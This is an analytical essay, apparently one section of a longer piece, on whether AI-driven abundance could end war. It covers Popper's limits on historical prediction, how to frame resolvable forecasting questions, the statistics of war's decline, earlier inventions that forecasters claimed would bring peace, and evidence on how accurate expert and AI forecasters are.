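The studies of war and income come from a much slower world than the one AI could create, so their evidence may not apply to leaders who have minutes rather than days to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. In that version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within even 24 hours.

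Estimates of how wealth affects the risk of war have the same problem. Suppose researchers established that each doubling of income had cut the risk by 20%. If that pattern continued through a thousandfold rise in income, about ten doublings, the risk would fall by 89%. But if the effect stopped at the income of today's richest countries, further growth would not lower their risk at all. Past data can't distinguish these possibilities, because no country has ever had an income far above today's highest.

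### Forecasters with something to sell

Musk says he has decided to look on the bright side of AI. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* comments that this choice "conveniently serves his own interests", since his companies make AI and humanoid robots. *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that forecast in June, around the time Musk's company SpaceX listed its shares.

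In the March interview, Diamandis asked when SpaceX would start launching data centres into space. Musk said he couldn't answer because the company was in its "quiet period", when it has to be careful about what it says in public before selling shares. Minutes later he forecast the size of the world economy in 2036. Investors may sue over a misleading launch date, but nobody can sue him if the world economy merely triples. A speaker with something to sell therefore has little reason to make such a forecast precise. (People who warn about AI can have interests too, including attention, donations and rules that would hold back their competitors.)

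### Popper on predicting history

Popper also made a more general argument, which would count even against forecasts from people with nothing to gain from them. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, he attacked the belief that history follows laws that let us foresee its course, with Marxism as his main example. He argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can predict that growth scientifically.

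Popper's crucial claim is about knowledge. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason for it: "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." For example, anyone who had known in 1957 how the internet would work would already have had that knowledge in 1957. Popper accepted that this argument was not a proof, and he separately developed one meant to show that no scientist or "calculating machine" can scientifically predict its own future results. If he was right, even a superintelligence could not predict its own discoveries.

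Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the crucial claim is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever nobody knows yet, then nobody knows it now, but this doesn't prove that there will be any. The article grants that experience suggests there will be plenty. Its more important point is that being unable to know all of the future doesn't stop us from knowing some of it. Some people predicted television without knowing how to build one, and Hassabis can predict cheap fusion power in the same way.

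The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under certain conditions, but distinguished them from prophecies, which are unconditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses only because the solar system is isolated and keeps repeating the same movements, and human society is neither isolated nor repetitive. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. Conquest became less profitable partly because labour became expensive, and AI could make labour cheap again.

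Drexler argues conditionally that rivals have less reason to fight if they expect an enormous gain that war would destroy, so Popper's objection does not apply to his argument. The claim that AI will end war is open to the objection because it implies that no later discovery, such as a weapon that makes a surprise attack safe, will bring war back. Nobody could know this without knowing what people will discover. *Revisiting Popper* (2009) supports Popper's view that sociology and economics have no general theories that can predict large historical changes. The claim that AI will make war less likely is more modest, because it describes a tendency that could be real even if some discovery outweighed it.

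Musk seems to accept such a limit for politics. When Diamandis asked him whether democracy could keep up with AI, he replied that it was "hard to predict what happens" in the singularity, a period of change so rapid that nobody can predict what comes after it. He was not as cautious about the economy.

### Writing a question that has an answer

A resolvable question is worded so that, by a set date, observers will agree on the answer. "AI abundance will end war" could become:

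> If AI raises inflation-adjusted world output per person to at least ten times its 2025 level by the end of 2040, will fewer interstate wars start in 2041–2060 than started in 2006–2025?

A panel named beforehand would have to decide whether AI caused the growth, and the list of wars would come from an agreed dataset. Each choice makes the question easier to answer but leaves something out.

| Choice | What it leaves out |
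|---|---|
| Abundance means ten times the output per person | Whether most people and countries share in it |
| War means at least 1,000 battle deaths between states | Civil wars, and wars fought mainly by robots |
| Abundance arrives by 2040, and counting ends in 2060 | Wars on the way to abundance, and wars after 2060 |
| The comparison is with 2006–2025 | Other changes between the two periods that could explain the result |

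The threshold for abundance is imprecise because output is hard to compare when prices change a lot. Lichtenberg reports that Musk expects deflation, a general fall in prices, to become the main economic challenge. Suppose an economy has 90 units of ordinary goods and 10 beach houses, and everything costs 1. AI then raises the number of goods to 9,000, and their price falls to 0.01. There are still 10 houses, but each now costs 10. At the old prices, output has risen from 100 to 9,010, or about 90-fold. At the new prices, it has risen from 100.9 to 190, which is less than double. Statisticians usually use a measure between the two, and their choice could decide whether the economy passes the tenfold mark.

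Counting battle deaths was a sensible way to measure war when people did the fighting. But if robots destroyed each other and one country then surrendered, it might lose its independence without anything that counts as a war. Counting wars this way also gives equal weight to a war that kills 2,000 people and one that kills 200 million.

If a world war in 2035 prevented the growth, the question would be cancelled, as bets on a rejected policy are in futarchy, and nobody would count that war. The question is also only about whether there are fewer wars. A question about whether there are none would be closer to the original claim, but a single border war would then lead to the same answer as ten large wars.

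Hassabis could fairly object that he was talking about conflicts over resources, so a war over Taiwan's status would not count against him. The question could cover only wars over resources, but someone would then have to judge why each war started. Meierding and Lebow still disagree about whether Iraq invaded Kuwait mainly for its wealth.

### Multiplying the four links

Another way to assess the claim is to put a number on each of the four links from AI to peace: abundance, sharing, changed wants and action on them. At 70% each, the chance that all four hold seems to be

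0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 24%.

This is correct if each 70% is the chance that a link holds given that the earlier ones have held. But people often estimate each link separately, and the links are probably correlated. Suppose the world is equally likely to be cooperative or hostile. Each link has a 95% chance in a cooperative world and a 45% chance in a hostile one, so the average is still 70%. The chance that all four hold is now

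½ × (0.95⁴ + 0.45⁴) ≈ 43%.

It is higher because each link that holds is evidence that the world is cooperative, and in a cooperative world the other links will hold too.

One link can also make another less likely. If very fast growth left most of the wealth with a few owners, abundance would make sharing less likely. If sharing had only a 50% chance once abundance arrived, and the other three links still had a 70% chance each, the chance of all four holding would be about 17%. Without knowing how the links are related, four estimates of 70% could give a combined probability anywhere from 0% to 70%.

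The result also depends on the number of steps. Someone who divided the same argument into eight steps and gave each a 70% chance would get 6%. A sceptic can make almost any argument look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, unless the estimate for each step rises as the steps get smaller.

The 24% is the chance of reaching peace by this route only. If the chain always leads to peace when it holds, and peace has a 30% chance of coming about in some other way when it doesn't, the total chance of peace is 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.30, or about 47%. So even if peace came as forecast, that would not show whether abundance caused it.

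### Never testable, or not testable yet

The forecast "AI will eventually end war" is untestable in principle. It has no deadline, so a war in 2100 would not refute it, and no period of peace would prove it, because war could return the following year. A version with a time limit, such as "No interstate war will start in the twenty years after abundance arrives", could turn out to be false, but if it came true, it would not show that war had ended for good. How long a peace would have to last to be convincing depends on how rare wars were before. Nobody will observe what the same world would have been like without AI, so any claim about what AI caused will rest on comparisons and on evidence about how AI affected decisions.

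Other claims can be tested, but only later. It will eventually become clear whether AI and robots can multiply output tenfold, whether governments funded mainly by AI revenue still leave office when they lose elections, and whether the winner of a race for advanced AI brings peace. Historians with access to the archives may also learn whether the prospect of abundance made leaders more careful. But these answers may come too late to help governments that are deciding now whether to race.

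## How long would peace have to last to show that war had ended?

Great-power wars are so rare that several decades can pass without one even if nothing has made them less likely. Suppose they start at random, once every 35 years on average. The chance that none starts in *T* years is then

e^(−*T*/35).

If wars between great powers start at random, once every 35 years on average, the chance of a peace lasting at least 35 years is 37%. The chance falls below 5%, a common standard for ruling out luck, only after about 105 years. By the usual count, no great powers have fought each other since 1945, and a peace of 81 years has about a 10% chance at this rate. But Chinese and American armies fought in Korea until 1953. If China was already a great power then, the peace has lasted 73 years, which has about a 12% chance.

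Suppose that advanced AI arrives and peace follows. AI might have had no effect on the rate of great-power war, halved it to one war every 70 years, or ended such wars altogether. The last two columns of the table show how many times more likely the peace would be under the second and third possibilities than under the first.

| Years of peace | Chance if AI changed nothing | If AI halved the rate | If AI ended such wars |
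|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 37% | 1.65 times | 2.7 times |
| 70 | 14% | 2.7 times | 7.4 times |
| 105 | 5% | 4.5 times | 20 times |
| 210 | 0.2% | 20 times | 403 times |

Someone who initially thought AI was equally likely to have halved the rate or left it unchanged should be only 62% confident that AI had halved it after 35 years of peace. A single war would refute the claim that AI had ended such wars, but it would barely help show whether AI had halved the rate, because the chance of exactly one war in 35 years is 37% at the old rate and 30% at half that rate.

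### Is war already declining?

The same problem has kept researchers from agreeing on whether war was already declining before advanced AI. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a decline, reporting falls in many kinds of violence. For war, he relied mainly on the "long peace" after 1945 and the calmer years after the Cold War. According to an essay from the Chicago Council, he attributed the decline to the spread of democracy, trade and the belief that war is illegitimate. A review from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, notes that Pinker described a "jagged, reversible" decline, so a new war doesn't refute him.

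One objection is that people start the count in 1945 because the deadliest war on record ended then, and almost any period looks peaceful after that. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, compares this to the Texan sharpshooter who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. It also quotes the historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who in the 1850s took the nearly forty years of peace before the Crimean War as proof that war was declining. If wars began once every 35 years on average, there would be a 32% chance of a gap that long.

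### Why a few wars dominate the totals

The sizes of wars make this question even harder to answer than their timing does. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset explains his 2018 study of 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003. His estimates imply that, above about 7,000 battle deaths, wars ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. Out of 100 wars that kill at least 10,000 soldiers, about 30 would kill at least 100,000, nine at least a million, and two or three at least ten million. Those two or three would probably account for most of the deaths in all 100 wars.

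Clauset illustrates this with people's heights. If Americans' heights varied as much as the sizes of wars but had the same average as now, 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring them in random order would meet a long run of tiny people and might conclude that Americans were shrinking. In the same way, the death toll of any half-century depends mostly on whether it includes a giant war. The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths in Clauset's data, the same number as 16,600 wars of the minimum size combined.

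Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, found the same pattern in 565 conflicts over the past 2,000 years, counting civilian deaths as well. Conflicts that killed at least five million people began 93 years apart on average, so sixty years without one prove little. They also estimated that the true average size of a conflict is at least one and a half times the recorded average, because the record is too short to include the worst that could happen. Many of the older figures are very uncertain (estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China run from 8 to 36 million dead), but the general result held when Cirillo and Taleb varied the figures or removed some of the conflicts.

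### Replaying two centuries of war

Clauset tested the long peace by simulating histories in which the odds of a war being large never change. He kept the date of each of the 95 wars but drew its size at random from the whole list, and repeated this many times. He then counted the wars in the top quarter by size, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths.

In the real record, 19 large wars began between 1823 and 1939, about one every six years. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, about one every 13 years. Even so, 62% of the simulated histories contained a 64-year stretch at least as peaceful as the later period.

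Clauset also ran the simulations forward from 2003 to see how long the peace would have to last before it could be distinguished from luck. University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018) quotes the answer from his original paper: if large wars kept to their post-war pace, it would take "at least another 100–140 years". With no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter, and the war in Ukraine has already ruled out that scenario. He concludes that how often wars start and how large they grow may have changed since 1945, but not dramatically.

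The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic in *Only the Dead* (2019). In a passage that Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes, he reports that, leaving aside the world wars, the rate at which states started conflicts quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War. It then fell by more than half, which could still leave it well above where it began. He told Ohio State University's Mershon Center that the process of escalation behind the two world wars is still in place. His earlier estimate of how long to wait was close to Clauset's: 150 years after the last major war, as Popular Science reported in *Is War Really In Decline?*

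### Evidence of a real change

Other researchers have found a change, even in the data Clauset used. In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) searched for the year that best divides the wars into two groups with different patterns of battle deaths. They used the full range of war sizes, whereas earlier work had concentrated on the largest wars, and found that 1950 was the most likely dividing line. Nygård told Science Norway that wars since the Korean War have killed a quarter as many people as those before it. In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) also found a change around 1950, but another around 1910. The period from 1910 to 1950 may therefore have been unusually violent, which would make the peace since 1950 less remarkable.

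The strongest evidence comes from a better list of wars. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, point out that Clauset's source includes early wars only if Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so it leaves out many wars in Asia and Africa. This makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. The first Opium War between Britain and China, for example, began during the longest gap in the list, from 1828 to 1846.

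Spagat and his co-authors used the Project Mars dataset, which covers 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Up to 1950, an average of 1.34 wars began each year. At that rate, about 82 should have begun between 1951 and 2011, but only 49 did. If that rate had not changed, the chance of so few wars would have been less than one in 10,000.

The evidence that wars have become less frequent is weaker for larger wars. Among wars that killed more than 4,178 soldiers, the median for the whole period, there were 28 where the old rate predicts about 40. If the rate hadn't changed, there would be roughly a 3% chance of a count that low. The best reading of the dispute seems to be that conventional wars have probably become less frequent, but the data can't show whether the very largest wars, which cause most of the deaths, have also become rarer.

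The conclusion also depends on how researchers measure a war. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, studied 570 civil and interstate wars and found a likely decline after 1947 only when he divided deaths by world population. Dividing by population makes sense for estimating one's own risk of dying in battle, but Clauset objects that it amounts to assuming that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. The world's population has grown so much that this adjustment nearly always produces a decline.

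Better medicine also complicates the count. Spagat and colleagues discuss Tanisha Fazal's argument that army doctors now save soldiers who would once have died, so some conflicts now have too few battle deaths to count as wars. They reply that saving lives is part of the decline. Fazal's point matters more for a forecast about AI, because AI that improved medicine could reduce battle deaths even if states fought as often as before.

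A recent review, *Is War in Decline?*, concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general has not necessarily declined. In 2025, 16 researchers were still debating the question in *Is the decline of war a delusion?* (Gartzke, Spagat and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers could detect an effect of AI sooner by counting conventional wars than by counting only great-power wars. At the post-1950 rate in Project Mars, about 16 conventional wars begin every 20 years. If AI left that rate unchanged, the chance of nine or fewer wars in 20 years would be less than 5%, and if AI halved it, the chance would be about 72%. Two decades could therefore be enough to detect a halving if researchers already knew the old rate. If they had only two 20-year counts to compare, a fall from 16 wars to eight would be weaker evidence, because luck alone would put eight or fewer of the 24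 wars in the second period about 8% of the time.

### The count in 2025

Researchers will have to measure any effect of AI against a world that has recently become more violent. The latest figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which counts a conflict once it causes 25 battle deaths in a year and a war once it causes 1,000. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) gives these totals for 2025:

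| Measure | 2025 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts involving at least one state | 65 | Most since 1946 |
| Wars | 13 | Most since 1992 |
| Conflicts between states | 8 | 2 in 2023 |
| Deaths from organised violence | About 244,600 | Second-highest since 1994 |

Interstate conflicts included those between Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and India and Pakistan. PRIO also lists clashes between Thailand and Cambodia. Russia's war in Ukraine killed at least 94,700 people, about 62% of the world's battle deaths, so an armistice there could more than halve the total even if AI played no part.

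The choice of baseline could decide whether a forecast appears to succeed. According to Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, the number of conflicts between states doubled from two in 2023 to four in 2024, then doubled again to eight in 2025. If there were four in 2035, an optimist could report that the number had halved since 2025, and a pessimist could report that it had doubled since 2023. Using an average over many years, chosen before the results are in, would prevent this. It would also help because an unusually bad year is likely to be followed by a better one, so measuring from 2025 would tend to make later years look like an improvement.

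### Knowing why peace has lasted

People can become confident that something has ended by understanding what causes it, as well as by counting the years without it. An international commission certified the eradication of smallpox in December 1979, just over two years after the last natural case. Two years without cases couldn't show on their own that the disease would never return, but doctors also knew that it spread only between people and had no animal host to return from.

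Nobody understands war that well, but partial knowledge would still help. Clauset told Nautilus that a model that included where wars happen, who fights them and why might shorten his estimate of 100 to 140 years. In the earlier example, if good evidence about a mechanism made it four times as likely that AI had halved the rate of great-power war as that it had changed nothing, confidence in the halving would be 80% before any peaceful years had passed. Thirty-five years of peace would then raise it only to 87%.

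Such evidence could come from crises, which are more common than wars. Suppose great powers face 20 serious crises in a decade, and leaders badly misjudge their rivals in half of them. If AI cut that share to a quarter of crises, there would be about five misjudgements instead of ten. At the old rate, there would be only about a 2% chance of five or fewer. Ten years of crises could therefore provide as much evidence about misjudgement as two centuries of peace could about war. Researchers would still have to show that fewer misjudgements lead to fewer wars.

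They would also have to look for effects that increase the risk of war. Clauset suggests that some causes of peace may eventually produce causes of war. For example, closer economic ties may provoke nationalism, which can make war more likely. A mechanism can therefore work as its supporters expect and still leave the total risk of war unchanged.

Explanations are more convincing if people propose them before they see the peace. Spagat and colleagues argue that the Korean War explains the change around 1950. North Korea failed to conquer the South, American-led forces then failed to conquer the North, and leaders on both sides learned to keep their wars limited. This explanation is plausible, but earlier statistical work had already pointed to 1950, and nuclear weapons are an obvious rival explanation. Fagan and colleagues warn that researchers who insist on a cause for every change they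 detect can bias their results.

Forecasts about AI can avoid this problem if their supporters name the mechanism in advance, as Drexler has done.

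## How have earlier forecasts of this kind turned out?

For more than 150 years, inventors, financiers and philosophers have predicted that some new machine or economic change would end war or settle how people should be governed, and have explained how it would do so. War has continued so far, although many of these forecasters were right about the technology or about what the next war would be like.

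### If enemies could see and hear each other

In August 1858, ships finished laying the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. In *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph*, Field recalls preachers all over the United States asking whether nations would now "learn war no more". President Buchanan expressed a narrower hope for peace in his reply to Queen Victoria's first message, wishing that the cable would be "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship between the kindred nations", meaning Britain and the United States. He evidently still expected wars, because he also proposed that all Christian nations declare the cable neutral so that messages could pass "even in the midst of hostilities".

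Forecasters thought the telegraph would bring peace by removing misunderstanding. Gannett, a Boston minister, preached that "Men who talk together daily cannot hate or disown one another." But he doubted that the telegraph would make people more virtuous, and he warned that people often wrongly assume that anyone who has the means to an end will achieve it.

The cable failed within weeks. Intelligible signals stopped on 3 September, according to a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand's collection. Ships laid a lasting cable in 1866, after the Americans had fought a civil war between regions that already had telegraph lines. Fast messages could also help start wars. In 1870 Bismarck shortened a telegram about the Prussian king's meeting with the French ambassador so that it read like an insult, then gave it to the press. France declared war within a week.

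Buchanan's narrower hope came true, since Britain and the United States have not fought each other since. They had already been at peace since 1815, though, and they got through their worst crisis of the period, in 1861, without a cable. An American warship had seized two Confederate envoys from a British steamer, and the news took almost two weeks to cross the ocean, which gave both governments time to calm down.

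In a 1917 letter, Orville Wright recalled that he and Wilbur had expected their aeroplane to make further wars practically impossible. They thought that if each side could watch the other from the air, neither could win by surprise, and no government would start a war it could win only by wearing its enemy down. Aircraft did make surprise harder in the trenches of the First World War, but governments had started that war anyway, and it became the slow, destructive kind that the Wrights had thought governments would avoid. Satellites later came closer to what the brothers had hoped for, as the United States and the Soviet Union relied on them from 1972 to check that the other was keeping to arms treaties.

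### Free energy and a new kind of state

The radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi made the forecast that most resembles current ones about AI. Narodny (1912), in *Marconi's Plans for the World*, quotes him as predicting that the wireless era "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". He expected that within two generations, radio waves would carry all the power people used, along with heat, light and something to fertilise fields. Governments would own the generating stations, and would therefore end up owning the railways, ships and factories that depended on them. This would eliminate the great corporations and create "a semi-socialistic state" in which everyone received some free energy.

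People usually quote only Marconi's remark about war, which follows his account of plentiful power and public ownership. The World Economic Forum's *10 predictions for the future that got it wildly wrong* (2016) says he expected more open communication between nations to prevent war, but he gives no reason in the interview. He later mentions that some of the waves might have military uses.

Europe was at war less than two years later, and its navies used radio to direct their fleets. Nobody has supplied a country with power by radio, so a defender of Marconi could say that his condition was never met. Marconi was partly right about ownership, since France nationalised its electricity industry in 1946 and Britain did so soon afterwards, though not because of radio. He also had a commercial interest in promoting radio. He told Narodny that an Atlantic cable cost $4 million, whereas he could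 equip radio stations on both shores for less than $150,000.

### War too terrible or too expensive to fight

Other forecasts relied on fear. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Book excerpt* (2022) cites H. Bruce Franklin's *War Stars*, which describes how nineteenth-century Americans came to imagine superweapons that would win a war to end all war.

Richard Gatling, who patented an early machine gun in 1862, often appears in such stories. In a letter written twelve years after the Civil War, quoted in American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling and His Gun*, he said he had watched soldiers come home dead, mostly from disease. He thought a gun that let one man do the fighting of a hundred would "supersede the necessity of large armies", so fewer men would be exposed to battle or sickness. The stronger claim, that he meant "to make war so horrible that it would end wars", comes from his granddaughter's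 memory, according to Civil War Guns' *The Gatling Gun* (2018). During the war, he recommended the gun to President Lincoln for "crushing the present rebellion".

Armies grew after Gatling invented his gun, though he had expected it to make them smaller. More than 60 million men served in the First World War, because generals whose enemies also had machine guns wanted more soldiers. Gatling's prediction fits the late twentieth century better, when accurate weapons helped make mass armies obsolete.

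Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, wrote to the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories would "perhaps" end war before her congresses did, according to the Nobel Peace Center's *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize*. He thought that once two armies could annihilate each other in a second, all civilised nations would "recoil with horror and disband their troops". National Geographic (2017) gives slightly different wording, with two army corps in place of two armies. Nobel died in 1896, half a century before anyone had a weapon of roughly that power.

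Ivan Bloch, a Polish banker and railway builder, studied the question much more thoroughly. In *The Future of War*, six volumes published in 1898, he argued that rapid-firing rifles, smokeless powder and better artillery had made attacking across open ground almost suicidal. He predicted that both sides would dig in, the war would last for years, and hunger, debt and revolution would decide it. His English publisher asked on the title page whether war was now impossible. Bloch's view was that governments could no longer gain anything from war, though he knew they could still start one.

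Bloch described the Western Front sixteen years early, and revolutions did break out in Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. He was less accurate about how the war would end, since governments fed and paid for their armies for longer than he expected, and one side did win. His largest error was to hope that the generals would see that a quick victory was impossible, because most of them still planned for one in 1914.

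In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest no longer paid. He reasoned that a modern country's wealth consists largely of credit and contracts, which a conqueror can't carry away. If Germany seized the Bank of England's gold, the panic would spread to German banks that had lent to British firms. Angell warned that war remained likely for as long as people believed conquest paid, but he is often misquoted as having declared war impossible just before it broke out.

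Angell was right that the First World War would ruin its winners, who were left with huge debts and received only a fraction of the reparations they demanded from Germany. But he was too confident about the economics of conquest. Peter Liberman found in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that Nazi Germany extracted a great deal from the industrial economies of western Europe, because a ruthless occupier can make businesses and workers cooperate.

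Bloch, Angell and the Wrights all argued, like Drexler, that leaders who understood how much they stood to lose would hold back. Their estimates of the losses were good, but leaders either didn't believe them, thought they could win before the losses mounted, or feared that waiting would be worse.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons have come closest to bearing out Nobel's idea. No two nuclear powers have fought a war on anything like the scale of the world wars. But they kept their armies and have fought each other on a smaller scale. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the mountains at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons.

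Scholars disagree about how much nuclear weapons helped keep the peace. John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the memory of the Second World War, and the superpowers' satisfaction with what they already had, would have kept the peace without them. Statistics haven't settled the question because there are so few pairs of nuclear states. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reported in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015) that earlier results implied such pairs were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Using methods they considered better suited to rare events, they found no significant difference. Estimates that depend so heavily on the method are a poor basis for a confident conclusion. It seems safest to say that nuclear weapons probably made leaders more careful but also created a small chance of catastrophe.

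In a 1951 essay, Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something unforeseeable happened, one of three things would come about by the end of the century: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after most people had died, or a single world government with a monopoly on the major weapons. He expected the quarrel between Russia and the West to continue until Russia had plenty of atomic bombs, and then to become an atomic war.

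To his credit, Russell set a date for his forecast, and by that date it had proved wrong. He had left out a fourth possibility, a hostile but fairly stable stand-off, which is roughly what happened. Any list that claims to cover every possible future is worth checking for the same omission. But a forecast can fail because of luck. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If that was about right, Russell's fear was reasonable in 1951, though his near-certainty was not.

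### The last form of government

Francis Fukuyama's essay *The End of History?* (1989) is the best-known modern forecast about political orders. Fukuyama, then an official at the US State Department, argued that liberal democracy had no serious rival left as an idea of how to run a modern society. In his view, fascism had been defeated in war, and communism was losing its appeal because it could not make people prosperous or give them equal recognition. By "history" he meant the contest between such ideas, not events in general, and he expected terrorism, nationalist violence and wars involving states still "in history" to continue.

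Fukuyama's forecast looked good for about fifteen years, as dozens of countries became democracies. The trend then reversed. According to the Varieties of Democracy project, autocracies outnumbered democracies in 2024, by 91 to 88, for the first time in two decades. Fukuyama's defenders can reply that no autocracy has offered an ideology with the worldwide appeal communism once had, and that many dictators still hold fake elections, which suggests that people still believe in real ones. The forecast is also hard to refute because it gives no date.

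In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama himself accepted another objection to his thesis, that history can't end while science continues, because new technology can change what people are like and therefore what kind of politics suits them. He was thinking of biotechnology and drugs, but the objection, like Popper's point about unforeseeable discoveries, also counts against any claim that AI will produce a final form of government.

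### What a list of failures can show

These failed forecasts of peace are not a fair sample. Writers remember them because they are ironic, and the World Economic Forum's list contains only mistakes, so it can't show what share of all such forecasts failed. The list also includes a banker who dismissed the car as a fad, which someone could use to argue that people expect too little of new technology.

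Counting the earlier forecasts doesn't help much either. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a short record, gives (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2). If five inventions were supposed to end war and none did, the sixth has a 1 in 7 chance, or about 14%. If someone finds 45 more such inventions, the chance falls to 1 in 52, or about 2%. The answer depends on how hard people look for failures, and the formula assumes that AI is one more invention of the same kind, which is the point in dispute. The earlier forecasts would also have failed even if a later invention were going to end war.

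There is a reasonable case that AI is different. The telegraph, the aeroplane and the machine gun changed what leaders knew or what their armies could do, but the same people still made the decisions. AI might advise those people, negotiate for them or make some of their decisions, and decision-making is the stage at which Bloch's and Angell's arguments failed. However, supporters of each earlier invention also had a reason to think it was special. Gannett thought the telegraph was different because no government could monopolise it, but governments soon controlled or censored many of the lines.

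The cases help show where such arguments fail. Bloch's research was excellent, but he was wrong about what governments would do with it. Anyone who makes a similar argument about AI therefore needs evidence about how leaders behave as well as what AI can do.

### How well experts forecast politics

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, avoided the problem of selection by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the answers. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he gathered more than 27,000 forecasts over nearly two decades from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. They typically estimated the probabilities that something, such as a country's growth or a party's share of power, would rise, fall or stay about the same.

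The experts did only slightly better than someone who gave all three outcomes equal probability, and worse than simple formulas that assumed recent trends would continue. About 15% of the things they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the things they called certain did not. Specialists did hardly better than well-informed people from other fields, but how people thought did matter. Those who explained everything through one big idea did worse than those who combined many small ones, and they did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality. The claims that abundance will end conflict and that AI will end democracy both rest on one big idea of this kind.

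Most of those questions covered a few years. Tetlock, Christopher Karvetski, Ville Satopää and Kevin Chen scored longer-range forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023). Experts had made these forecasts in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose two subjects that change slowly, which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

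Specialists made more accurate forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons but not about borders. One plausible reason is that a country takes years to build a bomb and needs facilities that experts can watch, whereas borders tend to move when a state collapses, as the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia did. Accuracy also fell faster with time for forecasts about borders. Even 25 years of results can depend on one event. When the researchers examined how slightly different histories would have changed the scores, they found that an Iranian bomb by 2022 would have increased the specialists' lead, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it.

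This is mildly encouraging for some AI forecasts. The question of how many chips and power stations a country will have in ten years resembles the one about bombs, but the question of whether its democracy will survive looks more like the one about borders.

### Forecasts about AI itself

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on short-range questions. Participants estimated risks to humanity up to 2100, then spent months in teams trying to change each other's minds, mostly without success. By 2025 the institute could score their answers to 38 shorter-range questions. The table compares the groups, using AI specialists for the three rows about AI.

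| Forecast from 2022 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.4% | 3% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability given to the actual results on four AI benchmarks | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI reached the gold-medal level in July 2025. The experts' median forecast had been 2030, and the superforecasters' had been 2035. Both groups badly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did so by more, despite having the best general record. But the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, partly because both expected too much of some other technologies, such as cheap hydrogen.

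The institute found that people who did well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about the long-range risks than people who did badly, so the short-range results are not evidence that the experts are right about extinction.

Although some forecasts have underestimated AI, other bold forecasts have been too optimistic. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million self-driving taxis on the road the following year, but the company didn't begin a small service in one city until 2025. The Olympiad needed only software, while Tesla had to deal with streets, regulators and rare accidents. Abundance also needs machines in the physical world, so the taxis may be a better guide to when it might arrive.

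The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, began in 2025 and asks new questions every month of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from AI companies. In its first results, the typical expert expected that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity or the car, and gave roughly a one in three chance that it would matter as much as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. Because the same people answer each time, the panel will gradually show which of them forecast accurately. Its questions have mostly been about AI's abilities, use and economic effects, where forecasts can be checked quickly, so a good score would not show that someone understands the causes of war.

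### From months to decades

By 2026, AI systems were among the best forecasters. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, for the first time, and another came second (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from a lead of 20 points in spring 2025.

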